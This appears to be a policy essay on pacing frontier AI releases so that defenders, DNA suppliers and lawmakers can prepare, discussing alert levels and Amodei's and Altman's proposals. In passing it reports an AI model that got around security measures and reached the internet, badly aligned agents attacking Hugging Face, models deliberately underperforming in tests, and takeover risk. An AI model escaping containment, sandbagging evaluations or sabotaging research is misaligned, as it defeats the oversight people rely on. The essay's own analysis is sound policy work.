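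That warning about loss of control is much more specific than anything people could learn from using a chatbot, and it did not depend on a release. But any company could have dropped out without METR disclosing it, and companies could remove private information. METR also admits that, partly to protect its relationships with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support or did not think important.

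Demonstrations reach more people. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians and anyone who reads the news would learn that AI can do something no human had managed, but a hospital or a ministry wouldn't learn what to do about it. A demonstration is more useful when the precaution is obvious. METR gives the example of an image generator without safeguards. People who know that it can make photorealistic pictures of anything can be more suspicious of what they see, even if they never use it.

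Government testing informs people who have the power to act, but it may come late. Fortune (2026) reports that in June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. If a company releases a model 15 weeks after its staff start using it, the government would get access nearly 11 weeks into internal use at the earliest. The 30-day period would not begin at all for a model the company never releases.

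Kwon and Casper show that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act place some duties on companies' internal use of their own models. Large developers in California must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, and New York's law has a similar rule. The EU's Act probably applies when a company uses a model for its own purposes in Europe, though nobody has tested this. The AI Futures Project worries that these three laws will also delay releases, and so widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use.

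But these duties are light. Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively". Regulators get summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently check them. The public gets less, because companies must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to outsiders. A company can therefore disclose less to the public about its best model, if it keeps that model to itself, than about a weaker one it sells.

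A company can start earlier, whichever method it uses. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It accepts that secrecy offers some protection against theft and that companies may need to delay full disclosure. But a company can announce that its model has a dangerous skill without explaining how to use that skill. If Anthropic had done this when its staff began using Mythos, the volunteers who maintain open-source software would have had six more weeks to find help before the first reports arrived.

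## How should releases be paced if the aim is preparedness?

A company usually releases a model when it is ready to sell and seems safe enough. If the company wanted to leave society better prepared, it would also check what other people had finished since the last release. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance or reach the public, without stopping altogether. The evidence on warnings suggests a procedure for it:

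1. Name the hazard, meaning a particular harm that a particular model would make more likely.
2. List the protective actions that would reduce the harm, and who has to take each one.
3. Estimate how long each action takes, including the time people need to notice the danger and decide what to do.
4. Measure progress in a way that outsiders can check.
5. Release the model, or go on to build a stronger one, when enough of the work is finished.

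The last step covers two decisions because withholding a model from the public does little about dangers that arise inside the company. The company should hold back the release if the hazard is criminal use, but it has to hold back internal use or further training if the hazard is that the model sabotages the company's own research.

"Enough" rarely means everything. By the cost-loss reasoning that forecasters use, another month's wait is worthwhile as long as:

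expected harm that the month's work would prevent > benefits that people lose by waiting a month

If people do the most important preparation first, each extra month of delay prevents less harm than the one before. Delay also stops helping against crime once criminals can get a similar model elsewhere, so the company may as well let defenders use its model then.

A fixed waiting period would be simpler than making release depend on finished preparations, but the time needed varies. A legally required 90-day wait between finishing a model and releasing it would be long enough to patch a single software flaw, far too short to change how an industry checks its orders, and pointless for a model that adds no new hazard. People could also let the 90 days pass without preparing. If release depends on the preparations being finished, the company has a commercial reason to help, for instance by paying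 for repairs.

The calendar's advantage is that anyone can check a date. Under the procedure, a company might choose targets that are easy to meet, or a few slow organisations might hold up a useful product for years. It would help to set a deadline by which the company must either release the model or explain publicly why it needs longer.

### A flaw, a DNA order and a law

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is much better than any public one at attacking software, guiding someone through making a dangerous virus, and doing AI research unsupervised. In the table, the time for DNA screening is a guess. The other times come from Project Glasswing and recent AI laws.

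| | Fixing software flaws | Screening DNA orders | Passing a law on AI research by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Maintainers, then users | DNA suppliers and regulators | A legislature, then an agency |
| Time needed | Two months for one flaw, longer for hundreds | About two years | Eight months to three years |
| Measure of progress | Serious flaws patched, and patches installed | Disguised test orders refused | Law in force, agency staffed |
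| What the company does meanwhile | Gives defenders access and delays general release | Releases the model with dangerous biology blocked | Keeps the model out of unsupervised research |

*Software.* If the model finds 400 serious flaws and maintainers patch 100 a month, about the rate during Glasswing, patching takes four months. Users need another month and a half to install the last patches, so the work takes five and a half months in total. Attackers had a model comparable to Mythos after four or five months. If the company pays for enough help to double the rate of patching, the work takes three and a half months and finishes in time. Hiring maintainers therefore shortens the wait needed by two months. Users may also need to update faster, now that AI can turn a published fix into an attack.

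Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Since 2009, some large suppliers have voluntarily screened orders by comparing each one with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is, but an attacker needs only one careless supplier. In a 2023 test, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. The results of test orders are therefore a much better measure of progress than the share of suppliers that claim to screen.

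Suppose updating the screening software takes six months and bringing in the remaining suppliers takes another 18. Partial screening protects people much less than partial patching, because each patch closes one way in, while an attacker refused by one supplier can try another. The company can still release a general-purpose model during those two years if it blocks help with dangerous biology in the public version and gives the unblocked version only to scientists it has vetted.

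Those safeguards won't help once someone publishes a comparable model without them, so the two years matter mainly for deciding when to begin:

latest useful start = expected arrival of the hazard − time the action takes

If that model is 12 months away and screening takes 24 months, work on it should have started a year ago. Pacing releases can't make up for a late start on slow actions like this one.

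*Law.* California's first law on catastrophic AI risk took effect 37 months after ChatGPT appeared, while the EU amended its own act in just over eight months when it faced a deadline. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) points out that passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models. Holding each model until a legislature has responded to it therefore makes little sense. Legislators can pass one law that sets the tests and gives an agency power to act on the results, so that the slow work of legislating happens only once. Until then, a company can keep its model from doing unsupervised research and still sell it to the public.

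### Alert levels and drills

Forecasters usually issue warnings in stages. In the United States, they issue a hurricane watch about 48 hours before they expect dangerous winds and a warning about 36 hours before, and local officials assign different tasks to each. Staged warnings suit hazards whose probability is low or rising, because people can take easy precautions early and save more demanding ones for later. AI developers and governments could issue staged warnings about cyberattacks.

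| Level | Trigger, agreed in advance | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A model completes part of a serious attack in tests | Hospitals list their exposed machines; governments fund maintainers |
| Watch | An unreleased model completes whole attacks unaided | Selected defenders get access; maintainers start repairs |
| Warning | Testers expect attackers to have a similar model within two months | Everyone installs patches at once; hospitals disconnect what they can't patch |

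Under these invented rules, Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos in April 2026 would have started a watch. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so testers could have expected a comparable open-weight model as early as August. The warning would then have begun in June, while maintainers still had time to ask for help.

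Agreeing on the triggers beforehand reduces the time people spend deciding, which gives them as much extra time to act as earlier notice would. Sceptical firefighters near Parkfield moved their engines after an earthquake alert because their departments had already agreed to do so. The alert changed nothing at the electricity company, which had no task to carry out. An AI alert would be just as useless to a hospital or ministry that had no assigned task.

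Drills show whether people can do the tasks, and how fast. A hospital that rehearses installing an urgent patch may find that it needs three weeks, because nobody knows which machines run the program or who is allowed to switch them off. The third step of the procedure should use that figure instead of a guess. Regulators could also rehearse questioning a company and reaching a decision, to find out how long it would take them.

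When an alert ends without harm, the agency that issued it should publish what triggered the alert, what people did, and whether the evidence points to a false alarm, a hazard that has yet to arrive, or one that people averted. The agency should also state the probability beforehand, which probably does more to keep people responding.

The comparison with weather fails in several ways. Unlike a forecaster, a developer can postpone the event and stands to gain or lose money depending on the alert level. Forecasters can check their methods against thousands of past storms, while AI testers have only a few serious cases. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test. Finally, a dangerous capability stays and spreads, whereas a storm passes. An AI alert should therefore be lowered when people have finished their defences, or when better evidence shows that the danger was smaller than testers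 thought, and never just because a few weeks have passed without incident.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political ways to control how fast automated AI research advances, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to press headlines collected in The AI Daily Brief.

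The signers asked for the ability to slow down, which leaves open when to use it and what to do with the time. The ability is still worth having early, because auditors need training and governments need ways to check how companies use their chips. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a slowdown with almost no preparation, but that preparing would make the slowdown more effective and less costly.

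The group responded to the letter with several options:

- *A temporary pause.* Companies stop improving their best models, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- *Shares of computing power.* Companies use perhaps 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Publication spares regulators from having to tell safety research from other research, since a company that used this share to strengthen its models would also be helping its competitors.
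- *Older models for research.* Companies may use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months ago to help with AI research.
- *A limit on risk.* Outside assessors with access like an employee's estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a set level.

The last option is the closest to the procedure, because companies could move faster when they had good evidence of safety. In the group's example, each company may run a 1% risk per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance that at least one caused a takeover would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The group acknowledges that this is enormously high compared with aircraft safety standards, but thinks racing at full speed could be worse. It also expects companies to pressure the assessors, and by December it was arguing against this kind of pacing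 for now.

A rule based on society's preparations would face similar pressure. But it is easier to check whether a supplier refused a test order than whether a model has hidden goals, so companies would have less room to argue about the results.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down that September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

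He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, that democratic countries and their companies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also face mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Companies would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

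Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. Staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during those days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The company plans to keep general releases paused until its filters against misuse improve. The delayed training run is due in January at the earliest. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

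By the procedure's standard, the pause in releases is the best of these steps because Anthropic tied it to a named hazard and to work that reduces that hazard. The training delay lasts at least six weeks regardless of progress, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January. Anthropic decides what counts as enough, although its evaluators may be able to report it if it judges badly.

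Nearly all the work also takes place inside the company. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). These fixes could make its models harder to steal, though we can't tell from their number how many serious weaknesses remain. The fixes don't help a hospital or a DNA supplier prepare.

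The 14-day wait gives outsiders little extra time to prepare. Maintainers took two weeks on average just to write a patch for a serious flaw that Mythos had found. The 14 days also start when training ends, and the public may not know then that the model exists. A waiting rule would help society more if companies published the model's capabilities on the first day of the wait.

If a company waited long enough before using a new model to help build its successor, people outside the company could use the model first, reversing the internal-public gap. The AI Futures Project lists this as an advantage of its nine-month rule. The public got a Mythos-class model 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. On that timetable, a wait of 14 or 90 days would be too short, but nine months would be long enough.

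### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's steps would delay AI progress. Lifland describes figures from the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of how progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. The group projects when AI would reach certain milestones with and without a policy, and takes the difference as the delay. Because nobody knows the right assumptions, the group gets a wide range of possible delays and reports the median.

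The group's median for the six-week training delay is two to three days, only about 5% to 7% of the postponement. The percentage is much higher for the waiting periods.

| Policy | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

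The difference probably arises because Anthropic postponed only one training run, while its researchers kept looking for better methods, which they can use when the run starts. A waiting period slows the research itself and applies again to each new model. Each model then arrives later and starts helping with the next one later, so the delays add up.

The comparison's assumptions favor the waiting periods. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the legal wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, and the 14-day figures assume that the policy lasts throughout the period of rapid progress. The model's results also depend on how much AI speeds up research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which supports the model's general premise. If progress depended mostly on large training runs instead, the six-week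 postponement could delay dangerous capabilities by much more than three days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back, and he may well be right even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's security staff also get the full six weeks to prepare protections for the next model before it exists. Everyone else gets two or three days, which is too short to finish any of the three actions in the worked example.

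### Altman and acceptable harm

Altman has gone back and forth on pacing. On 12 September, in reply to Amodei's first essay, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). That month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

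Altman pushed back in early October, arguing that the world should put up with some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). He did not think people should accept "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*).

By 30 November he wanted limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Landymore quotes him saying these limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want safeguards in place before each step up.

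These statements are consistent if they concern different hazards. People can recover from most scams, and society can learn from them, so it may be reasonable to release a model before every bank has improved its checks. That reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe, because nobody gets a second try after one. The cost-loss rule leads to the same distinction, since a larger possible loss justifies waiting at a lower probability.

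The same model can cause both tolerable and intolerable harm. A model that writes convincing scam emails may also help someone break into a power grid, and the company can't release the first ability without the second unless its safeguards work. The people who lose money to scams are often not the ones who benefit most from AI. A company that expects them to accept this harm could at least pay for some of their protection.

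Altman's November proposal resembles the procedure more than Amodei's waiting period does, because it ties each step to safeguards instead of a date. But it requires a way to measure how much smarter than people a model is, and agreement on how much smarter is too much. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and says the leading developers are unlikely to all agree easily on one.

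### What would the extra time be for?

When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying the dangers of AI with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see how things go wrong in current models. He believes even an extra year or two for alignment research, before AI becomes critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

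This is a good reason to think a year is worth more to alignment researchers now than in 2023. It doesn't apply to much of what the rest of society has to do. In 2023, without waiting for a stronger model, DNA suppliers could have improved their screening, governments could have paid software maintainers, and legislators could have written a law with triggers for later.

Amodei's measures would also gain much less time than he wants. By the AI Futures Project's figures, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would gain two to five months, depending on the milestone. The group thinks even a year or two would be too little, and that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. It favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement during the pause.

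However long a delay lasts, people can easily spend it deciding what to do, as they did after ChatGPT's release. A government that slows AI down for six months without a list of tasks may spend that time holding more hearings. Amodei mentions public deliberation as another use for the time, and people do need to discuss how society should use AI. But it helps to set a deadline for the decision each discussion is meant to reach, and to have maintainers and DNA suppliers working in the meantime.

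### Rivals, China and lost benefits

A company that waits alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is an example. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also speeds up the race towards superintelligence by trying to lead it, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

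A rule that applied to every company would largely remove the disadvantage, but companies can't easily write one themselves. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between competitors raise legal problems and would need government support. Until such a rule exists, a company can still do the parts of the procedure that don't require waiting, such as publishing hazards early and paying for defences.

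China is a harder problem, because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports that Amodei puts American companies' lead at rarely more than six to 12 months and wants to keep it by restricting chip exports. The AI Futures Project says that a slowdown in America would slow China somewhat too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. That seems right for developers that follow American work closely, but less so for one that makes its own advances.

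America's lead over China limits how long it can wait alone, so the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of many years requires an agreement with China. The lead matters much less for protective actions such as patching, because a patched computer resists an attack whichever country's model was used to plan it. If China is about to catch up, that is a reason to finish the patches sooner.

Slowing down also causes deaths if it delays new medicines. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. The harm depends on what a policy holds back. Blocking a few dangerous uses leaves most of a model's benefits in place, and the proposal to devote 70% of computing power to customers might even let people use existing models more. A long pause in training would delay any benefits that only stronger models can provide.

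Leicht has a different reply to people who want fast progress, which is that a moderate slowdown might prevent much harsher government action. If AI advances faster than society can cope with, frightened politicians may, for example, shut down a company or take control of the industry. This is speculative, but the US government's sudden restrictions in June 2026 make it more plausible.

### Who decides?

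Companies know the most about their models, but they also have the strongest interest in how releases are paced, so their motives invite suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing is a reason to have someone outside the company check the warning, though it doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

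Governments can misuse the power to hold models back. The AI Futures Project observes that a limit on computing power would treat every leading company alike, whereas officials could use a judgement about risk to punish a company they disliked. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal use, but only through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. The June process, in which officials approved OpenAI's customers one at a time, fell short of that standard.

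Under this procedure, different people can do these jobs. Independent testers can report what a model can do, and an agency can apply triggers that a legislature has already published. Neither is in a good position to know whether the preparations are finished. Software maintainers know how many flaws they still have to fix, and hospital staff who have just run a drill know how long an urgent patch takes them. The agency should be required to ask them before it lets a company go ahead.
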